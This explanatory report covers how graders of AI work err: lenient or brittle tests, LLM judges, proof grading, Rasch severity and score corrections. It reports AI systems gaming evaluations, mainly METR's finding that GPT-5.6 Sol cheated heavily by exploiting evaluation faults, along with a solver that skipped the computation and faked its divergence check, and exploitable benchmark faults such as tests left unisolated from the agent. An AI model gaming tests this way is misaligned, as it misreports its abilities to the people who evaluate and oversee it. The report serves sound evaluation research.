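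By the standard "mergeable as it stands", all 15 patches were bad and the tests passed four of them, so f is about 0.27. The reviewers also recorded whether each patch did what the issue asked. All 11 patches that failed the tests lacked the core function, and so did one of the four that passed. By this second standard, 12 patches were bad and the tests passed one of them, so f is about 0.08. Fifteen patches are far too few to estimate either number precisely, but they show how the same tests on the same work can be fairly strict by one standard and lenient by another.

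The patches that passed still had inadequate tests of their own, missing documentation or untidy formatting. Each of the 15 had at least three of the five kinds of fault that the reviewers looked for, so dropping any single requirement wouldn't have made any of them mergeable. METR points out that both projects are large and mature, with higher standards than a lot of software needs. The patches also changed far more code than those in the later study, which may partly explain why the result was so stark.

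A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a patch came to being mergeable. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the average issue had taken. These guesses are very rough, but they suggest that a merge rate of zero understates the value of the agent's work. METR ran the comparison partly to explain why experienced developers in an earlier trial had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, when test scores alone had suggested that the tools should help.

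### Faults in automatic checks

A lenient grader can sometimes be exposed without a human reviewer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 popular benchmarks for AI agents, wrote a checklist of good practice and applied it in detail to ten of them. They distinguish two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a positive result from the grader indicates success at the task. It has task validity if an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten in how they reported results.

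The false acceptance rate measures only failures of outcome validity. If an agent gets the required result through a shortcut, the grader is right to pass it, but the pass is still poor evidence of the ability being tested. Task validity can also fail in the other direction, when an agent has the ability but fails because the task is broken. The researchers ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the faults they found.

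| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The tests are not properly isolated from the agent | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Random test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
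| WebArena, use of websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench result is the easiest to turn into a false acceptance rate. An agent that does nothing never does acceptable work, so all its passes are false and its f is 0.38. It beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Whether this is leniency depends on the target standard. The impossible tasks include requests to change a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent that does nothing does leave the ticket alone. But it hasn't understood the airline's rules or told the customer, as the tasks were supposed to require.

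For KernelBench, we can give only a lower bound on f. Bad work that passes can't inflate a score by 31 points unless the grader passes at least 31% of the bad work. The SWE-Lancer fault allows an f of 1, but only for an agent that exploits it. Real agents seldom submit nothing or replace the tests, so figures like these describe the worst case. Zhu and colleagues were also looking for faults in popular benchmarks, and they counted a benchmark as flawed however small the fault's effect on scores. Their totals show that such faults were common in mid-2025, but not how much they inflated the typical score.

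A grading fault can be easy to fix once it is found. The same researchers used their checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with an unusually complex grader. One of its checks looked for a certain command in a database's log but not for evidence that the command had run, which alone inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another check passed agents so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug, and fixing it lowered success rates by ten points.

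### Weak tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench has a longer history of such audits. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces doubts about its test suites to work by Aleithan and colleagues in 2024 and Yu and colleagues in 2025. According to Zhu and colleagues, Yu's team found that agents could pass without a correct patch on 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 5.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting for weak tests changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the Verified leaderboard. A fault in about one task in twenty probably had such a large effect because the leading systems' scores were close together.

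The 5.2% is a share of tasks, and f is a share of bad outputs, so the audit doesn't estimate f. Its target standard was also narrower than METR's. It covered whether a patch resolved the issue, including edge cases the original tests had missed, but not style or maintainability. This partly explains how the audit could find a problem with 5% of tasks when maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

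The projects' own developers wrote the tests to check one specific change and had no reason to anticipate every other way of making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can also make the tests too strict. OpenAI has since stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, so these audits are now mainly useful for interpreting the scores that AI developers reported in 2024 and 2025.

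### A fluid dynamics program with no grid

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 13 kinds of industrial software from written specifications, and graded the results with hidden programs. One task was a fluid dynamics solver, which normally divides space into a grid of small cells and calculates how the fluid moves between them.

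One agent submitted a 134-line program with no grid. The specification gave the exact formulas for the test flows, and the program just evaluated them. It also had to report the divergence, which measures whether fluid has appeared from nowhere or vanished, and it always reported zero without calculating it. The program initially lost marks because of the name of one output field. When the researchers changed that name and reran the grader, the program passed every check.

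The grader for the fluid dynamics task accepted the program's own report of its divergence without recomputing it. In a task on laying out chip components, the same researchers had their grader recompute the total wire length from the finished layout, so a false report would have failed.

This proves that f is above zero for the standard "the agent can write a numerical solver", but we can't estimate how far above from a single program. The task may not have inflated any model's score, since the three models that passed it all wrote real solvers, of 1,115, 1,560 and 477 lines. But the grader would have given the same marks to a model that copied out the formulas, so only reading the code could establish that a model had this ability. Liu and colleagues therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the scores demonstrated it.

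They found one more fault that let bad work through. Some tasks gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases, so a program that converts chip designs into circuits could get 12 of 13 right and pass. That tolerance makes sense for slightly noisy measurements, but here the failed case came with a proof that the circuit was wrong. These two faults were unusual, since 24 of the 28 faults in the benchmark's graders rejected good work.

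### Right answers and valid proofs

Mathematics allows an especially clear comparison, because a solution can match the answer key yet be rejected by a mathematician for an invalid argument. *MathArena* (2025), a collection of recent competition problems, graded final answers mostly by program but had two human judges mark each proof, because automatic proof grading was not yet good enough.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Open Proof Corpus*, using 112 of MathArena's final-answer problems. They kept solutions that reached the correct answer, rerunning a model where necessary, and had human judges decide whether the reasoning was a valid proof. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Written guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain were meant to keep them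 from being too strict.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores when only their final answers were graded. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%, and o3 gave correct proofs for 59.5% of its answers.

The researchers don't state f for the standard "the solution is a valid proof", but we can estimate it if we read these figures as shares of all the problems. Out of 100 solutions from o3, about 40 had no valid proof, and nearly 30 of those had the right answer, so f is about 0.7. For Gemini, about 20 had no valid proof and eight of those had the right answer, so f is about 0.4. The same answer key on the same problems was much more lenient towards o3 than towards Gemini. When leniency differs between models like this, it distorts their rankings as well as their scores.

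The strict grading had errors too. Two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both marked, so Dekoninck and colleagues infer that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Mistakes at that rate could account for about half of Gemini's loss, but only a small part of o3's. The models are also old now, and the problems were mostly at high-school competition level. The lasting finding is that final-answer scores can't be converted into proof scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

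### Proof grading in late 2026

Language models can now do some proof checking, although they still make mistakes when they grade. The evidence on their grading differs for pass-or-fail decisions, average marks and the exact mark on a single proof.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared pass-or-fail verdicts from three inexpensive models with human verdicts on 1,000 solutions. Each model was given a reference proof and a marking guide. When a majority vote decided, the models passed 91.2% of the proofs that people had passed, so s was about 0.91. When all three had to agree, people had failed 14.5% of the proofs the models passed. That figure is a share of the passed proofs, so it isn't f, and neither is the share of bad patches among those that pass a test suite.

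*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) provides enough data to estimate f and s. A model voted eight times on whether each proof had an error, and people checked a sample of 600. All eight votes were favourable for about 42% of proofs, and people accepted 91.3% of those. They accepted about 48% of proofs overall. With human acceptance as the standard, a rule that requires all eight votes has an f of about 0.07 and an s of about 0.81. That rule is much stricter than an answer key, but it rejects nearly a fifth of the good proofs. The proofs also differ from those in the 2025 study, so only part of the improvement may be due to the grader.

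An automatic grader's average marks can look more reliable than its individual marks. The grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 models average marks that correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends that people confirm the marks on individual proofs. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) was more than a point too generous on 10.8% of solutions and more than a point too harsh on 12.2%. Errors this balanced barely change an average, but some of the generous marks went to proofs that rested on a false claim, which the grader had treated as a missing justification.

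Exact marks are the hardest to get right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as the use of a lemma without justification. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and none of the 20 language models tested did as well. The experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, but were within a point of each other on 85%. Marks from 0 to 7 don't give a single f, because f depends on which mark counts as a pass.

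Translating a written proof into a formal language and checking it by machine makes false passes rare, but one such system, *LeanSide* (2026), marked 20% of fully correct proofs in a trial as containing an error. People are still the strictest graders available for research mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes First Proof, a set of research questions that call for full proofs. Its authors graded the answers themselves.

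### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. It found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the evaluation or using methods the task forbids. The three rows below use the same runs and differ only in how they treat cheating.

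| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The suite contains few very long tasks, so a handful of results on them can change the estimate substantially. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also reports that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

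The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would have been far ahead of both.

METR doesn't estimate f here, and the three rows don't give a value for it. If the target standard is "the model completed the task within the rules", counting cheating as success accepts every cheating run that METR detected. Counting it as failure removes those false passes but leaves any that METR missed. Discarding the runs isn't neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. That is why the resulting interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

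The usual method fits this standard best, although it may understate what the model can do. It marks a run as a failure if the model cheats, even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

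Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were improving rapidly at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

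## Lenient judges: people and language models as graders

Many open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, a proof or advice, have no answer key, so a person or another language model has to grade the AI's work. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Model judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of outputs, but two of them can grade the same work very differently, as two people can.

### Severity as a number

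In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, a rater is severe if they regularly give lower marks than others would for the same work, and lenient if they regularly give higher ones. The many-facet Rasch model puts a number on this tendency. For a pass-or-fail decision it is:

log odds of a pass = θ − b − severity

The odds of a pass are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log odds are zero when both results are equally likely and positive when a pass is more likely. θ is the ability of whoever did the work, or the quality of the output if several raters mark the same output. b is the difficulty of the item. Severity is how far the rater's standard is above a reference point, so a lenient rater has a negative severity. All three use the same unit, the logit, and a rater who is one logit more severe lowers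 the chance of a pass as much as an item that is one logit harder.

If raters give marks on a scale instead of verdicts, the model also subtracts a threshold for each step up the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for summaries marked in five categories. In that paper, each aspect of a summary has its own b, because high marks are harder to get on some aspects than on others.

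Suppose a proof has a quality of 1.0 and the problem has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1.0, the log odds of a pass are 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, which is an 82% chance. For a stricter rater with a severity of 1.5, the log odds for the same proof are 1.0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which is a 27% chance.

Severity moves f and s in the same direction. If a good output has θ − b = 2 and a bad one has θ − b = −1, a rater with zero severity passes the good one 88% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time. At a severity of −1 those figures rise to 95% and 50%, and at +1 they fall to 73% and 12%. A more severe rater therefore passes less of the bad work but also rejects more of the good work. Some raters can't tell good work from bad, and a single severity number doesn't describe that problem.

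The statistical model only compares raters with one another, so its zero point has to come from outside. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. They fitted a scale to these ratings and compared it with one based on ratings from 11,143 people. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale, which suggests that the models have a higher threshold than people do for rating a comment as that severe. Similarly, if every judge on a panel is lenient, their ratings alone won't reveal it.

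### How often judges accept wrong work

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were extremely lenient judges in a teaching task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so f was typically above 0.75. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was passed by all 14 judges.

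Jain and colleagues call this tendency to approve invalid feedback agreeableness bias. It is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the experts 92.5% of the time. If a judge approves 96% of valid feedback (s = 0.96) and 75% of invalid feedback (f = 0.75), a system whose feedback is valid 92.5% of the time would score 0.94, and one whose feedback is valid only 40% of the time would still score 0.83.

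An earlier paper, *Judging the Judges* (2024), gives a simple model of how this could happen. In the model, a judge applies the criteria correctly some of the time and otherwise passes work at a fixed rate, whatever its quality. The share of the time that the judge applies the criteria is then s − f. For s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, the judge applies them 21% of the time and passes 95% of the work it grades the rest of the time.

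Some judges are just as lenient on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), by Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 problems. Seven language models also graded the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them, while the experts passed 67.7%. The experts therefore failed 32.3 of every 100 proofs. Llama must have passed at least 22.5 of those, even if it also passed every proof the experts passed, so its f was at least 0.70. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but its average marks were still up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

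A newer judge that was given a reference solution did better. In Grayzel's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 graded 200 olympiad proofs. Its agreement figures imply that it passed about 25 of the 143 proofs that people had failed (so f was about 0.17) and 53 of the 57 that people had passed. The reference solution may have contributed as much to the improvement as the newer model did.

The same judge can also be lenient in one subject and strict in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested two judges on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answer, and had to say whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler compared their verdicts with the answer key. The two ends of each range below are the results for the two small models.

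| Subject | Mistral Large: f | Mistral Large: s | Gemma 4 31B: f | Gemma 4 31B: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.66–0.72 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.36–0.38 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Biology | 0.61–0.65 | 0.75–0.99 | 0.45–0.57 | 0.75–0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.43–0.49 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Engineering | 0.20–0.36 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.48–0.51 |

In law, Mistral Large approved 72% of Gemma 3's answers, though only 33% were right. In engineering, Gemma 4 31B approved few wrong answers but only about half of the right ones. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, since the answer key counts a correct letter as right even when the reasoning behind it is bad.

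Judges find it especially hard to notice what is missing from an argument. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, planted errors in 95 proofs. Language models that judged each proof as a whole missed 17% of all the errors, but 37.5% of the hidden premises, which are assumptions that an argument needs but never states. The researchers also had a model rewrite each proof in small steps, with a reason for every change from one step to the next. When judges checked those steps, they missed only 9% of the hidden premises. The rewriting did not change how often they missed arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. Errors that models make on their own may be harder or easier to spot than these planted ones.

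Judges can be lenient outside technical subjects too. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models' responses respect human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio was about twenty to one. Another judge erred in the opposite direction.

### Judges that are too harsh

Language models that mark essays tend to be severe. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower average marks than the human reference. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points, or 2.72 logits. This is slightly more than the gap between the two raters in the proof example. The human marks came from practice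 websites that don't identify their raters, so it is uncertain how severe or lenient each model really is, but the spread between the models doesn't depend on the human marks.

Despite this spread, every judge's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks. Adding or subtracting a constant from all of a judge's marks doesn't change the correlation, so someone who chose a judge by correlation wouldn't learn how severe it was.

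A judge that has an official answer to compare against can also be strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded answers to questions about statutes. It passed only 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but failed 15% of those they considered right, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough.

So not all language model judges are lenient. The pattern plausibly arises because a judge looking for errors in a proof passes it by default if it misses an error. Essay marking has no such default, and an official answer gives the judge a reason to mark down any answer that differs from it.

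### Panels and rubrics

Adding more judges doesn't help much if they overlook the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When Jain and colleagues let their 14 judges decide by majority, the panel rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject feedback, the panel rejected 31% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

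A voting rule can make a panel more severe, but this usually lowers s as well as f. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority from Grayzel's three inexpensive judges cut f from about 0.16 to 0.07 and s from 0.91 to 0.78.

Agreement between judges can be misleading even when they follow a rubric, a list of points to mark separately. For *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues had four judges score 792 attempts by AI agents to draw scientific conclusions from maps of gene activity in tissue. The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.93 on average, but their mean score correlated at only 0.24 with whether the agent had reached the right conclusion. Failed attempts earned 46% on the rubric, against 72% for successful ones. Diks and colleagues use the rubric to measure partial progress, for which a failed attempt can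 reasonably get some credit. But anyone who read the rubric score as a success rate would greatly overestimate how often the agents succeeded, which was in only 6% of attempts.

### A new grader moves the level more than the order

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes. A language model grades each AI patch from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the change that developers actually merged. On two of these benchmarks, with 105 and 150 tasks, GPT-5.5 graded the work twice and Claude Opus 4.8 graded it once. Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher, but both models ranked the agents in the same order.

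The Rasch model predicts that two graders who differ only in severity will rank agents in the same order, as happened here, because the stricter grader lowers every agent's log odds by the same amount. The 11.5 points measure Claude's leniency relative to GPT-5.5, not relative to a human engineer. GPT-5.5 may have been too strict. When engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts on the main benchmarks, they rated five as wrong, and in all five it had failed a patch for leaving out details that the task never mentioned. Because a threshold of 75 points means something different for each grader, Shahidi and colleagues use the same grader for the life of a benchmark.

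A grader that never looks at the work can rank models correctly. The researchers tested one that read only the agent's own account of what it had done. It passed 90% to 96% of the patches, while the real grader passed 64% to 73%, but it still gave stronger models higher average scores. Its pass rates were so close to 100% that it had little room to register further improvement.

Updating the judge can also raise or lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked Sunkavalli's essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. A school that switched versions between two year groups would see a sharp drop in writing scores even if the students were equally good.

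A judge's ranking of systems is reliable only if it treats every system alike. In Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 77% of the time and Qwen 2.5 was right 72% of the time, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored them at 0.70 and 0.83, reversing their order. It had approved 99% of Qwen's right answers and only 75% of Gemma's. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, likewise found that a judge's scores for graduate-level proofs were similar to human experts' scores for only one model, GPT-5. A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the work. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli's judges were harsher towards good essays than weak ones, which narrows the gap between their scores. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

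### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows f and s can work back from the observed pass rate to the true one:

p = (p_obs − f) / (s − f)

This rearranges the formula for the observed pass rate. Epidemiologists have long used the rearranged version to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. A system with no good work would still score f, so the formula first subtracts f. A perfect system would score s, so dividing by s − f rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

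With an observed score of 0.69, s = 0.98 and f = 0.50, the formula gives a true success rate of 0.19 / 0.48, or 0.40. If f is really 0.40, the true success rate is 0.29 / 0.58, or 0.50. If an evaluator measures f as 0.50 on a sample of 100 bad outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.50. The correction magnifies errors more as s and f get closer together. For a judge with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, it multiplies any error in the observed score by nearly five.

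To measure f, someone has to grade a sample of outputs to the target standard, including some that the judge rejected, because the judge's verdicts alone don't show which outputs are bad. If the human graders use a looser standard, the formula gives the success rate by that standard. A second language model is a poor substitute for human graders because it may miss the same errors as the first.

The sample doesn't need the same proportion of good work as the evaluation, since the evaluator measures f and s separately. Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage over other corrections. But they assume the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is correct, not on which model produced it.

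That assumption fails in Fiedler's biology results. Mistral Large had f = 0.61 and s = 0.99 on Qwen's answers. Applying those rates to Gemma's answers moved the score from 0.70 to 0.24, much further from the true figure of 0.77. Measuring f and s on Gemma's own answers didn't solve the problem either, because they were only 0.09 apart and the 95% interval for the corrected score ran from 0 to 1. Error rates can also depend on whether the grader and the answering model are related. The proof grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* was built on o3, and it made more errors on o3's solutions than on those of the other models.

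Reusing f from other models sometimes works. Jain and colleagues estimated their judges' error rates from expert labels on five models, then predicted how often a sixth model's feedback was valid, with an error of about 1.2 percentage points. They call the assumption that these rates stay the same across models a strong one. This was a fairly easy test of it, because all six models gave valid feedback between 86% and 96% of the time.

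If every new model needs its own sample of human grades, an evaluator might do better to use those grades without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two options on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each of the seven judges they tried, the human votes alone gave a more precise estimate than the same number of votes used to correct the judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the judge was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

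### When human experts disagree

Human experts also disagree with one another, but on Sunkavalli's English essays they disagreed too little to explain the judges' leniency or severity. Two trained people had marked each essay, and their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the spread between the judges was 15% to 33%. On one set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the first person failed essays that the second had passed in 4% of cases, and the median judge did so in 66%.

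Disagreement about individual pieces of work is harder to dismiss. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned two experts to each problem where they could and had a third settle any disputes. This produces a single verdict, but that verdict can still be uncertain. In the Benchmark Factory review, the engineers called another 13 verdicts arguable, in addition to the five that were wrong. The grader's error rate was therefore 9% if all the arguable verdicts were right and 31% if they were all wrong. Reporting that range is more honest than picking a number within it.

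Evaluators can also use a human baseline, as METR did when it gave maintainers human-written patches to review alongside the AI ones. If the same rater marks a person's work and an AI's work on the same item, b and severity cancel out, and the difference in log odds depends only on θ. Suppose a panel passes 60% of human proofs and 40% of AI proofs on equally difficult problems. A panel one logit more severe would pass about 36% and 20%, but the difference in log odds would still be 0.81. Dividing the AI pass rate by the human one, as METR did, is a rougher adjustment, since the AI would score 0.67 with the first panel and about 0.55 with the second.

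A baseline corrects only for the severity that raters apply to everyone. If a judge prefers the style of machine-written prose, the AI keeps that advantage after the correction.

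## Strict grading that rejects good work

Several audits from 2026 found that graders rejected good work more often than they passed bad work. On some widely used coding and physics benchmarks, many answers recorded as failures were correct, and scores rose by tens of percentage points once researchers repaired the questions and the grading. The argument that evaluations overstate competence depends on the opposite pattern, so if these results are typical, benchmarks understate what AI systems can do.

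### High standards and brittle graders

A grader may fail a lot of work because it applies a high standard, as maintainers do when they refuse code that passes the tests. It may also be brittle and reject valid work for reasons unrelated to quality. A higher standard lowers p, because less of the work is good enough, while brittleness lowers s without changing p. Both reduce the score, so we can't tell from a low score which one is responsible.

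Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give a simple example of brittle grading. A question in the PHYBench benchmark asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The answer key has √6·P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the grader compares how expressions are written, so it gave the answer no credit.

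Software tests can similarly reject good fixes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a bug that crashed a date field when someone entered an enormous year. The bug report's only request was to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

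Aggarwal and Hu separate strict tests from unfair ones by asking whether every correct fix that a competent developer could write from the description would pass. If the description says that a function rounds 2.5 incorrectly, it is fair to test −2.5 as well, but unfair to require exact wording for an error message that the description never specifies.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

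An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, three of which mainly cause good work to be rejected.

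| Fault | What goes wrong | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify | Rejects good work |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Rejects good work |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Rejects good work |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Accepts bad work |

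The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a prompt that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The agents identified low-coverage tests, which are too lenient, as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. So about 15% to 28% of the broken tasks were mainly too lenient, and most of the others were too strict or unclear.

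Models can still pass some broken tasks. If they couldn't pass any with the first three faults, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but models had already reached 80.3%. Some of these passes may come from memory. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model remembered it from the project's release notes. When a test is too strict, a model that has seen the answer can therefore pass even though another model's good work is rejected.

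These figures count broken tasks, so they don't give f or s. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports estimates of both error rates from the company Datacurve. Datacurve ran ten model set-ups three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. By that standard, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, so f is about 0.09 and s about 0.76. These estimates are rough because Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and the language model's judgments could be wrong too.

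### SciCode

SciCode tests whether models can turn research-level science into working numerical code. Each problem has several steps, and a model must pass every step to solve it. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited all 65 test problems by redoing the science. It dropped one problem that had no unique answer and found 262 defects in the rest. Of these, 192 made the grader reject correct solutions, eight made it too lenient, and 62 did neither.

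Hu and colleagues judged that 150 of the 192 strict defects took specialist knowledge to recognise. One answer key had a sign error in a formula for rotations. One test required a precision that standard computer arithmetic can't deliver, and another depended on a particular sequence of random numbers.

Twelve models scored 45–60% on individual steps in the original benchmark and 84–98% in the corrected one. Their scores on whole problems rose more, from 9–27% to 69–92%, because a single false rejection fails the entire problem. If a grader passes 85% of correct steps and its errors are independent, a flawless solution to a five-step problem passes only 44% of the time (0.85^5). Counting the best of several tries similarly amplifies a lenient grader's errors, because one false acceptance is enough to pass.

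The correction also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth in whole-problem score. Most scores come from a single run on 64 problems, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The models wrote new solutions to the corrected problems instead of having their old ones regraded. Many of the corrected problems state a convention that the original left open, so clearer instructions account for part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues argue that these additions don't make the science easier. That is plausible for something like a sign convention, but they did all the reviewing themselves.

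### Failures in computer use

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these benchmarks, agents operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models reviewed the record of every run, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

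They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader had marked it as failed. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. One such task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The rate varied by benchmark, with good work rejected in five of 23 runs on WebArena and none of 24 on WorkArena.

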